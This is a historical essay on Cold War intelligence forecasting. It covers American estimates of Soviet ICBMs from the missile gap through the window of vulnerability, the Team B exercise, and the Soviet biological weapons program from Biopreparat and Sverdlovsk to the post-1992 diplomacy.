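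The same logic should have led McNamara to ask whether he needed 1,000 Minutemen, and politics partly explains why he went no lower. The Air Force wanted 2,600 by 1967. McNamara recalled that General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and ICBMs, had asked for 10,000 and began telling Kennedy what would happen "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". The Air Force chief of staff had reduced the request to 3,000. The Army and Navy, which had also favored the lowest forecasts of Soviet missiles, agreed with McNamara that the 1963 budget should fund only 100 more silo-based missiles, while the Air Force wanted 600.

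McNamara also remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more. Gordon's memorandum shows that the administration worried about this. Gordon thought that Congress and the public might now accept a slower buildup, but only with "strong Presidential support". McNamara probably chose 1,000 partly because he could defend it against people who wanted two or three times as many. The most lasting effect of the missile gap may have been to make a small force hard to justify politically, even after the estimates had changed.

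Whether better information would have led to a smaller American arsenal depends on how far ahead the information reached. An accurate forecast would have shown the Soviet Union with about a third as many ICBMs as the United States in 1966, but with more than 1,250 in 1970. With perfect foresight, McNamara might have built the same number of Minuteman missiles more slowly.

### The Soviet response

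In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly described the balance of forces. According to Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 American heavy bombers among the hundreds of aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union. He warned that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction". Khrushchev already knew that he was behind, and from the speech he and everyone else learned that the Americans knew it too.

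The following spring Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba, and historians still disagree about how much Gilpatric's speech had to do with it. He had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit American cities from close enough, so sending some to Cuba was a quick way to reduce his inferiority. In his memoirs, however, he gave the defense of Cuba against an American invasion as his main purpose. The weapons he chose suggest that this wasn't his only one. Short-range nuclear weapons would have been more useful against a landing force, while missiles aimed at American cities also improved the Soviet position in the wider contest with the United States. The exposure of his weakness therefore plausibly influenced him, although he had known about the weakness itself for years.

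American intelligence made another dangerous mistake during the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara said in the National Security Archive interview that the CIA had reported no nuclear warheads in Cuba. He later learned that there had been about 162, including some for battlefield use. He believed that most of Kennedy's advisers would have recommended an attack, including an invasion, if Khrushchev had not announced on 28 October 1962 that he was withdrawing the missiles.

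After the crisis, the Soviet ICBM force grew quickly. Two new missiles, which Americans called the SS-9 and SS-11, entered service in 1966 in silos spread across the country. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara interpreted the dispersed silos as an attempt to protect Soviet forces against an American first strike, an attack that would destroy so much of the Soviet nuclear force that the Soviets couldn't retaliate effectively.

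McNamara had some grounds for thinking that the Soviet Union feared an American first strike. He had rejected a first-strike force as unattainable, but American war plans targeted Soviet missile sites, and the United States had many times more warheads. When the journalist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviets were beginning to harden their silos, McNamara replied that if it was true, "thank God". A Soviet leader who expected his missiles to survive an attack would have less reason to fire them early in a crisis.

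It is hard to show that the American buildup determined the size of the Soviet one. McNamara later said that American superiority had stimulated the Soviet buildup. A 1995 study sponsored by the Pentagon, based partly on interviews with former Soviet officers, found that the Soviet Union responded to American technical advances, but attributed the number of Soviet weapons mainly to the defense industry's need for steady production. Humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis may have strengthened the case in Moscow for more missiles, but the crisis didn't necessarily cause the buildup that followed.

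### Soviet missiles outrun the forecasts

American estimators did not expect a buildup on this scale. In an October 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, they judged that the Soviet Union was not trying to match the United States in the number of its intercontinental weapons. This view also became common outside the agencies. A mid-1960s article in The New Republic put the American advantage at three or four to one and said the Russians "seem to have dropped right out of the arms race".

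McNamara's 1966 memorandum to Johnson contains forecasts that can now be compared with the results. He had already raised the agencies' figure for 1968 because construction of SS-11 silos had sped up.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 estimate, for fiscal 1968 | 514–582 | more than 700 by the end of 1967 |
| McNamara in 1966, for 1968 | 600–695 | more than 700 by the end of 1967 |
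| McNamara in 1966, for 1971 | 660–1,000 | at least 1,308 |

The figure for 1967 comes from McNamara's last report to Congress, as summarized in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 broadcast. The broadcast also reported unofficial estimates in Washington that the Soviet Union had since caught up with the American total of just over 1,000. The figure for 1971 comes from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which reconstructed the force from Soviet records. Its table leaves out some older missiles, so the true number was slightly higher. The top of McNamara's range was about a quarter too low, and the bottom was half the actual number.

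Public claims about the American lead changed more slowly than the number of missile silos. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a press report on the Soviet acceleration, describes McNamara dropping his promise that the three- or four-to-one advantage would last and saying only that the United States would keep a "substantial" lead.

Satellites could photograph only silos that were built or under construction, so agencies forecasting several years ahead still had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted. The agencies had overestimated Soviet ambitions in the 1950s, but by 1964 they assumed that the Soviet Union would settle for a smaller force than the American one. Embarrassment over the earlier error may have encouraged this assumption, although the small Soviet force of the early 1960s was also evidence for it.

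McNamara's staff were planning against technology the Soviet Union did not have. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a draft of November 1965, McNamara considered a more severe threat than the one in the National Intelligence Estimates. It would arise if the Soviet Union copied recent American advances, including multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. He thought this technically possible within ten years but not likely.

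The next year, McNamara attached dates and numbers to the worst case. The Soviet Union might have 50 SS-9s with MIRVs in 1971 and 150 in 1973, with half of the warheads landing within 1,500 feet of their targets by 1972. It deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974, and the comparable distance was about 2,300 feet, according to Podvig's records. McNamara was therefore preparing for better missiles than the Soviet Union would have by those dates, although his forecasts of their number were too low.

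The low forecasts did not leave the United States with a small arsenal, partly because it fitted many of its missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). McNamara kept the limit of 1,000 Minutemen but recommended MIRVs for 400 of them and new MIRVed missiles for 31 submarines, partly as insurance against a Soviet missile defense. By the mid-1970s American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads.

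### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In his 1967 speech, McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* summarizes his example, in which a heavy American missile defense would lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overcome it, leaving neither side safer. Critics of American defense spending broadened the idea, arguing that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet forces, bought too many weapons in response, and so provoked the Soviet Union to build more.

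Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned about vulnerable bomber bases in the 1950s, tested the first step of this argument, that officials habitually exaggerated Soviet forces, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from secretaries of defense's annual statements since the early 1960s, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two cases, and even the top of the range was too low in 42.

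Wohlstetter had good evidence that officials did not always overestimate the number of Soviet launchers and bombers, but weaker evidence for a general habit of underestimating. The forecasts he studied began after the missile gap, so they left out the largest overestimates, such as the 1960 forecast for mid-1961, which was at least 35 times too high. No underestimate in the following decade was nearly as large in proportion, although the underestimate for 1971 was off by more missiles than the overestimate for 1961.

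The 51 forecasts were also not independent. If officials wrongly believed in 1964, 1965 and 1966 that the Soviet Union would accept inferiority, their forecasts for 1968 would all be too low for the same reason, and the study may have counted a few persistent mistakes many times. Counting launchers also can't reveal errors about accuracy or MIRVs, which McNamara's worst case had exaggerated.

Wohlstetter wrote that American officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote this line and extend his attack on the action-reaction theory. They work for a policy institute that favors modernizing American nuclear forces, and they rely heavily on interviews with former officials. They cite Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense in 1979,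 who said of the Soviet Union that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

Brown's remark described the early 1970s fairly well, but it was less true of missile launchers by the time he made it. The Soviet total had leveled off at about 1,400 in 1976, though the number of warheads was still rising. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Richard Perle, argued that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minutemen contributed to the Soviet buildup by giving Soviet planners a fixed number of targets. If Perle is right, the Soviet Union did react to American decisions, though not as advocates of restraint had hoped.

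An official history of the arms competition, completed in 1981 and quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, was more moderate. It found that neither country had built its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and described "complex patterns of mutual influence". McNamara had similarly written to Kennedy in 1961 that the future Soviet force was uncertain because Soviet leaders might not yet have decided on it, and because American decisions would influence theirs.

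### Team B

Wohlstetter's article encouraged critics who thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1975, the year after it appeared, the president's board of outside advisers on intelligence asked for a competing assessment. William Colby, then the Director of Central Intelligence, refused. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, he doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies' own. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the competing assessment by 26 May 1976, against the advice of his top analysts.

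Fandom's *Team B* describes sixteen outside experts, divided into three teams, who received the highly classified information that the agencies used for their annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. One team studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft and another the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives, and its report is the one usually meant by "Team B".

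Giving the same evidence to a second group is a sensible way to find hidden assumptions. But this group's members were already known to take a dark view of Soviet intentions, according to a Virginia Military Institute history of the period. No third team started from the view that the agencies were too alarmed. The exercise could show that the evidence allowed a more threatening interpretation, but it was poorly designed to test whether that interpretation was correct.

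Pipes's team accused the agencies of mirror-imaging. American strategists mostly regarded nuclear weapons as a way to prevent war, and the team thought the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. The team argued that the Soviet Union did not see deterrence and the ability to fight a nuclear war as alternatives, and that its leaders might seriously believe they could fight such a war and win. It called the agencies' failure to see this "a grave and dangerous flaw". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the argument.

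The estimates were weakened by mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones, but recognizing this error did not show what Soviet leaders actually thought. The team inferred their aims largely from the scale of the buildup and from a reading of Soviet doctrine. A country might have built many of the same missiles because it feared an American first strike or because it had trouble slowing production at its defense factories.

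The team described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, when growth was slowing. It thought the Soviet Union might produce 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Garthoff concluded, in a passage that *Team B* quotes, that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. That conclusion is fair for the numerical estimates but may be too harsh on the general complaint about mirror-imaging.

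Team B nevertheless influenced the official estimates. By early 1978 the agencies were writing that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defense of the exercise written ten years later, links it to a broader shift in American strategy in the 1980s away from relying on the threat of mutual destruction.

### The window of vulnerability

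In the late 1970s the argument moved from Soviet aims to the survival of American missiles. Many claimed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would still have submarines and bombers, but these were thought less able to destroy Soviet silos. An American president could then retaliate only against cities, knowing that the remaining Soviet missiles would destroy American cities in return, so he might not retaliate at all. Americans used the term "window of vulnerability" for the period before new missiles could correct the problem.

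The danger was doubtful even if the Soviet missiles were as good as people feared. In 1980 the agencies estimated that American bombers and submarines could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. A Soviet leader would have had to trust that an American president would not use those forces after a huge attack on the United States.

The claim also depended on accuracy. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If *C* is that radius, the chance that one warhead lands within a distance *r* of the target is

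1 − (1/2)^((*r*/*C*)²)

Suppose that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 meters, that every warhead works, and that the attacker aims two at each silo. If *C* is 250 meters, the attack destroys about 86 percent of the silos. If *C* is 400 meters, it destroys 54 percent, and if *C* is 700 meters, only 22 percent. Out of 1,000 Minutemen, roughly 140 would survive in the first case and 780 in the last. Underestimating *C* by 150 meters can therefore make an attack look almost decisive when it would leave hundreds of missiles to fire back.

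Podvig found the Soviet side of this calculation in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. He compared the records with American estimates:

| Measure | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first MIRVed missiles | 470 m before Team B, 400 m after | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
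| Strength of Soviet silos | 5,000 psi, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |

The agencies had thus overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles before Team B, and their error then grew. In October 1977, the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts had expected a much more accurate generation in the early to middle 1980s and apparently mistook the improved versions for it. The Soviet government did not decide to develop missiles with an accuracy of 220 meters until 1983, and they did not enter service until 1988.

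In 1981 a National Intelligence Estimate put the chance that two Soviet warheads would destroy a given Minuteman silo at 75 to 80 percent. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991. He concludes that the window of vulnerability never existed.

Silo strength mattered because the strategists also compared what each side would have left after an attack. In 1978 the agencies thought that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number in 1979 at about 300. About 40 percent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, including the SS-11 silos that McNamara's staff had listed as "hard" in the 1960s.

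The agencies also expected the Soviet Union to keep adding warheads. In 1974 their forecasts for the mid-1980s ranged from about 7,000 to 14,000 ICBM warheads. In 1981–82 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988 if the Soviet Union ignored the limits in the SALT II arms treaty. Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and then stop. American analysts saw steady growth and assumed it would continue, as they had with bombers in 1955.

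Podvig argues that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to make sure it could retaliate. After a dispute in the late 1960s that insiders called the "small civil war", its leaders chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos. They later spent heavily on mobile missiles, warning radars and electronics that could withstand radiation. They also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but did not deploy it in this period. That decision would be hard to explain if they had been planning to destroy American silos.

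This evidence is less conclusive than his evidence about accuracy. A government that hoped to win a nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive one, so strong silos and mobile launchers fit both interpretations. The canceled warhead is stronger evidence. His accuracy figures are also limited, because the tests covered about 6,300 kilometers and a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. But missiles usually become less accurate over longer distances, so correcting for this would probably strengthen his conclusion.

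Fear of the window of vulnerability helped win support for the MX, a large new ICBM, and the Trident II, an accurate submarine-launched missile. Podvig thinks it eventually helped open the way for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. These weapons also had support because Soviet foreign policy had alarmed many Americans and the Soviet Union really was building up its warheads.

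The MX missile outlasted the argument for it. Its supporters had wanted a missile that could survive a Soviet attack and then destroy Soviet silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under General Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but still recommended building the MX and putting it in the existing Minuteman silos that were supposed to be vulnerable. The Soviet SS-19 was one of the main missiles behind the fear of such an attack. In 1985 American intelligence changed its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy from about 220 meters to about 390, which agrees with the Soviet records.

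## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1972 to 1992

In the 1960s American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos under construction. Satellites helped much less with biological weapons, which are germs and toxins used to kill or disable people, livestock or crops. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty renouncing these weapons just as it was beginning the largest biological weapons program any country has run. The United States publicly accused it of cheating in 1980, but Western governments did not learn how big the program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

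### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons program. Over the next few years the country destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. Britain, which had already ended its own program, proposed an international ban. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft had included a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection, and that American and Soviet negotiators took out both.

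The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but it allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes. A laboratory could therefore lawfully keep dangerous germs to test a vaccine. Whether it was breaking the treaty depended on how much material it had and what the work was for, and no inspector had the right to check.

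Soviet leaders had decided to break the treaty before they signed it. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and can't be more exact because the official papers are still secret. The two men wrote the main history of the program together, relying heavily on interviews with scientists who had worked in it. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928. The new program was to use genetic engineering, then a new field, but none of the ministries that built Soviet weapons had expertise in modern biotechnology.

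### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, created the organization later known as Biopreparat. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes it as a network of apparently civilian biotechnology and drug enterprises that hid weapons work. Christopher Davis, a physician who spent ten years on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped debrief the program's first defector. He writes that a general ran Biopreparat under the ultimate control of the Ministry of Defense, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of its 52 sites.

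Besides Biopreparat, the program included facilities run by the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants existed mainly to start production if a major war seemed near, so the program did not need to stockpile its full wartime output.

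Published figures for the program's staff range from 9,000 to 70,000, largely because they count different groups. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports the figures of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. They appear here beside Davis's:

| Who the figure counts | Alibek | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's scientists and engineers | 9,000 | not given |
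| Everyone at Biopreparat | 40,000 | at least 50,000 |
| The Defense Ministry's institutes | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The Agriculture Ministry's weapons scientists | 10,000 | not given |
| The whole program | about 70,000 | at least 65,000 (the sum of his figures) |

Neither Alibek nor Davis worked from published payrolls. Alibek's three large groups add up to 65,000 people, and the rest of his 70,000 worked for the Academy of Sciences, the Health Ministry and other bodies. Davis's higher figure for Biopreparat may include the agricultural scientists, though he doesn't say so. If it does, the two counts are nearly identical.

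None of these totals shows how many people made weapons. Davis notes that some Biopreparat sites were workshops or garages. Many employees did not officially know what they were working on. About 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, were cleared for offensive work.

### Suspicions in the 1970s

The program had attracted suspicion abroad by 1975. In September of that year, six months after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, a British newspaper reported that the Soviet Union was suspected of violating it. Another report the following June cast suspicion on six Soviet plants. American intelligence was also watching a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals.

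*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their verdict that American intelligence from the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Hardly anyone was working on the subject. After Nixon's decision and the treaty, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and reassigned or retired the people who understood these weapons. Davis recalls that as late as 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous.

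### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident in the Soviet Union that had supposedly killed thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the story through declassified American documents. That same October, an émigré told the CIA that 40 to 60 people had died in Sverdlovsk in May. The CIA knew that the city had a suspect laboratory but judged the evidence too weak to blame a weapons accident.

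After more detailed reports came early in 1980, analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. They had apparently held some of this evidence for months without knowing what to look for.

In March 1980 the American agencies concluded in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that an accident at the military laboratory had caused an outbreak, probably of anthrax affecting the lungs, and that the laboratory had released more of the germ than peaceful work would need. All the agencies except the State Department saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department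 agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but did not think there was enough evidence that production was continuing. Its caution was reasonable, because an accident in April 1979 could not show what the laboratory was doing a year later.

The United States took the matter to Moscow that month. The Soviet news agency replied that anthrax was common in the region, that people had caught it from tainted meat, and that Washington was looking for an excuse to speed up the arms race. Five days later, Beecher (1980) reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* that President Carter's administration had decided to reject this explanation categorically.

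Some American scientists found the Soviet account more convincing than their government did. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence. Much of it was second-hand, from Soviet doctors, and he doubted that the sources understood what they were describing. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual.

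Meselson was right to question the sources, but the professor's account was weak evidence. In a city of more than a million people, a foreigner could easily have missed an outbreak that killed a few dozen.

In 1986 Soviet health officials briefed Meselson in Moscow, and in April 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings he had arranged in the United States. Meselson called the Soviet explanation of tainted meat "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anthrax Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1988) went further, calling the evidence behind the U.S. government's charges "largely discredited".

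In the early 1980s the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, could not substantiate the accusation. The agencies' overreach on yellow rain gave observers some reason to distrust their claims about Sverdlovsk, which were correct.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government let Meselson bring a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993. The researchers examined tissue slides that local doctors had kept, which showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes. They also interviewed survivors and families and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.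 Livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, which tainted meat would not explain.

The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* puts the death toll at 68. American documents from 1980 had reported unofficial estimates as high as 2,000. American agencies also thought the deaths went on too long for inhaled anthrax alone, so they supposed that later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. But forgotten research from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, so it could explain the later deaths too.

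The study could not establish whether the laboratory had been making weapons. Meselson's group thought the amount released was small enough to have come from defensive research. American weapons veterans thought it must have been far larger, and Alibek later said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. People involved in the program blamed the accident on maintenance workers who had failed to replace a filter.

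### What the defectors added

American intelligence had a fairly good outline of the program by 1985. In the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), several agencies described secret research institutes across the Soviet Union, which would keep only small quantities of new agents until a war. Civilian plants, chosen and equipped in advance, would then switch to weapons production within days or weeks. The agencies believed the new agents did not yet exist in large quantities. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a report accusing the Soviet Union of using biotechnology in an offensive program.

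Leitenberg's later findings support much of the 1985 memorandum. The Soviet Union had plants in reserve for wartime production, and in 1990 its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified agents. But the memorandum was less certain than its outline suggests. The agencies could not firmly link any weapons tests to the new research, and they noted that the program could be limited to work that might count as defensive. They also wrongly treated yellow rain as a proven case of biological or chemical attack, which could give skeptical readers a reason to doubt their sounder judgments.

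Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that Pasechnik revealed the enormous size and ambition of the Biopreparat network, including its work on genetically engineered germs. Western agencies had been trying to infer the purpose of such institutes from buildings and scientific publications, and Pasechnik could tell them directly what his institute was for.

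Alibek, who had outranked Pasechnik, added an overview of the whole program in 1992. Other defectors left in the same period, and the American and British governments became confident enough to tell the new Russian government that offensive work was still going on. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration's accusations, which many had thought exaggerated, had understated the problem.

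Some later accounts overstated the program. Davis wrote in 1999 that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with biological warheads ready before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever possessed such a weapon. He wrote that the delivery systems it did have could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Governments and experts who have underestimated a program for years may find it hard to doubt later alarming reports about it.

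### Why the size of the program came as a surprise

The program was hard to see from outside because almost everything it used had a civilian purpose. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a large biological weapons program, and then sees a photograph of a big new fermentation plant. He judges that a country with such a program would have a plant like this nine times in ten, and that a country with only a civilian industry would have one eight times in ten. The photograph should raise his estimate from 30 percent to only about 33. A missile silo is far more informative because it has no civilian use. (Inspectors looking for secret AI work among ordinary data centers would have a problem much like the fermentation plant.)

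A human source could have supplied what the photographs lacked, but before Pasechnik there was no source of his rank. The Soviet government kept the program more secret than its nuclear weapons because biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, were illegal. Zilinskas thinks that even on the General Staff only a few people knew of the decision to expand the program. Historians have still learned more from former Soviet scientists than from declassified American intelligence.

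Davis mostly blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only nuclear weapons mattered. Nixon's decision had left the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and of little use. Western officials then assumed that Soviet leaders had concluded the same, another case of mirror-imaging. Nuclear blindness may also help explain why Western officials were slow to notice that Iraq was starting its own program.

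Western officials guessed correctly what some Soviet officers thought. Zilinskas describes a faction in the Soviet Ministry of Defense in the late 1960s that also considered biological weapons ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear force, but this faction lost the argument.

Fear of damaging arms control may also have mattered, but it fits poorly with Washington's public accusations. The Carter administration confronted Moscow within months of the first solid reports about Sverdlovsk, though it had less to lose than it would have had in 1975 because relations were already collapsing over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration repeated the charge for years. Reluctance to disrupt diplomacy is much clearer after 1989, when Western governments had excellent evidence and kept it private.

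### Quiet pressure on Gorbachev

President George H. W. Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection. The Berlin Wall had just come down, and the two men had to deal with the future of Germany.

Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal, and Hoffman's documents show them arguing over how to respond. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry drafted a proposal to say that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the official position that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

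On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defense industry, sent Gorbachev a selective and partly false account of the program. On 17 May James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised the matter with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, during a limousine ride. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. In August he answered Baker from a prepared text that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons". He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that "lying is always unproductive".

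Western leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. Gorbachev had given up large numbers of missiles and tanks in other agreements, but he would not admit to it. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew of the program, while Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter. Gorbachev's officials also lied to him, and he was losing control of the country. The Politburo had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program, so it was planning to hide the evidence well before Pasechnik left.

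American and British specialists first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came home more suspicious than before. Unlike analysts studying satellite photographs, they could examine equipment and question the staff. They also knew from Pasechnik's information where to go and what the answers should be.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he ordered the program to end, and in May he said publicly that the military had caused the outbreak. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin made the public admission only because the United States forced him to.

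Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program but left them in their jobs. More defectors reported that work was continuing. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow, in which Russia agreed to open the Ministry of Defense's biological sites. Talks on how to open them went badly from 1993 and ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

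In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames the principle of reciprocity, which Soviet negotiators had persuaded the State Department to accept in 1990. It allowed Russian experts to visit American and British sites if Western experts could visit Russian ones. The Russians then requested access to American military and commercial facilities, knowing that the United States would refuse. When it did, they could claim that the Americans were the ones hiding something.

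Reciprocity gave the Russian negotiators leverage, but the West might not have gained access without it. The Soviet government still denied having a program and was unlikely to accept inspections of its own country alone. Leitenberg puts more weight on Yeltsin's lack of interest and on military officials who wanted the talks to fail. Those officials were in charge and could probably have found another excuse.

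Western funding secured more access to laboratories than the talks did. American and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry laboratories to civilian work, which gave foreign scientists access to them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002), about fifty centers had worked partly or wholly for the weapons program. The military laboratories, where suspicion remained strongest, were still inaccessible.

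### What earlier knowledge would have changed

If a spy had told Washington about the expansion in 1972, soon after Soviet leaders approved it, the United States could have refused to join the Convention unless it included inspections, but the Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected them. American security would not have changed much either way. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the treaty because he thought the country didn't need them, and he had not made this conditional on Soviet behavior.

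In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson defended Nixon's decision to end the American germ program on the ground that a country can't persuade others to give up a weapon it keeps itself. That argument might not have prevailed if the Soviet program had been discovered early. In the 1950s, Congress had voted for more bombers on the mere suspicion of a Soviet lead, and proof of a huge, illegal germ program would have put any president under pressure to restart the American one. If a president had done so, the Convention might have collapsed, and other countries would have had less reason to forgo biological weapons.

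Western governments would have gained most from working on defenses. According to Zilinskas, every NATO country was poorly prepared for a biological attack, even one not accompanied by nuclear weapons. Better vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance would have been useful whatever Moscow decided, and would not have threatened anyone. Their protection would have been incomplete, since much Soviet research aimed to defeat medical defenses. Governments also cannot prepare for every threat, and in the 1970s Western governments did not know that this one deserved the money.

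Earlier knowledge of the program might also have led to trade restrictions that slowed it. In their 1985 memorandum, the American agencies judged that Western technology had been central to the rapid progress of Soviet biotechnology. By then, other Western countries had largely replaced the United States as suppliers, so an American embargo alone would have caused only a temporary delay. A joint embargo in the 1970s might have done more, if the allies had believed the evidence.

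It is less likely that earlier knowledge would have persuaded Soviet leaders to stop. In 1990 the West had Pasechnik's testimony, and the Soviet government badly needed Western goodwill, yet fifteen appeals failed. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in the 1970s, wanted Western credits and technology, which gave the West some leverage over him too. But he was in a much stronger position than Gorbachev, and his generals had just won approval for the program.

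### The secret American program that did not exist

Many Soviet officials made the opposite mistake, thinking that the United States had only pretended to give up biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that his visit was superficial. Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said that the Americans were still developing these weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same.

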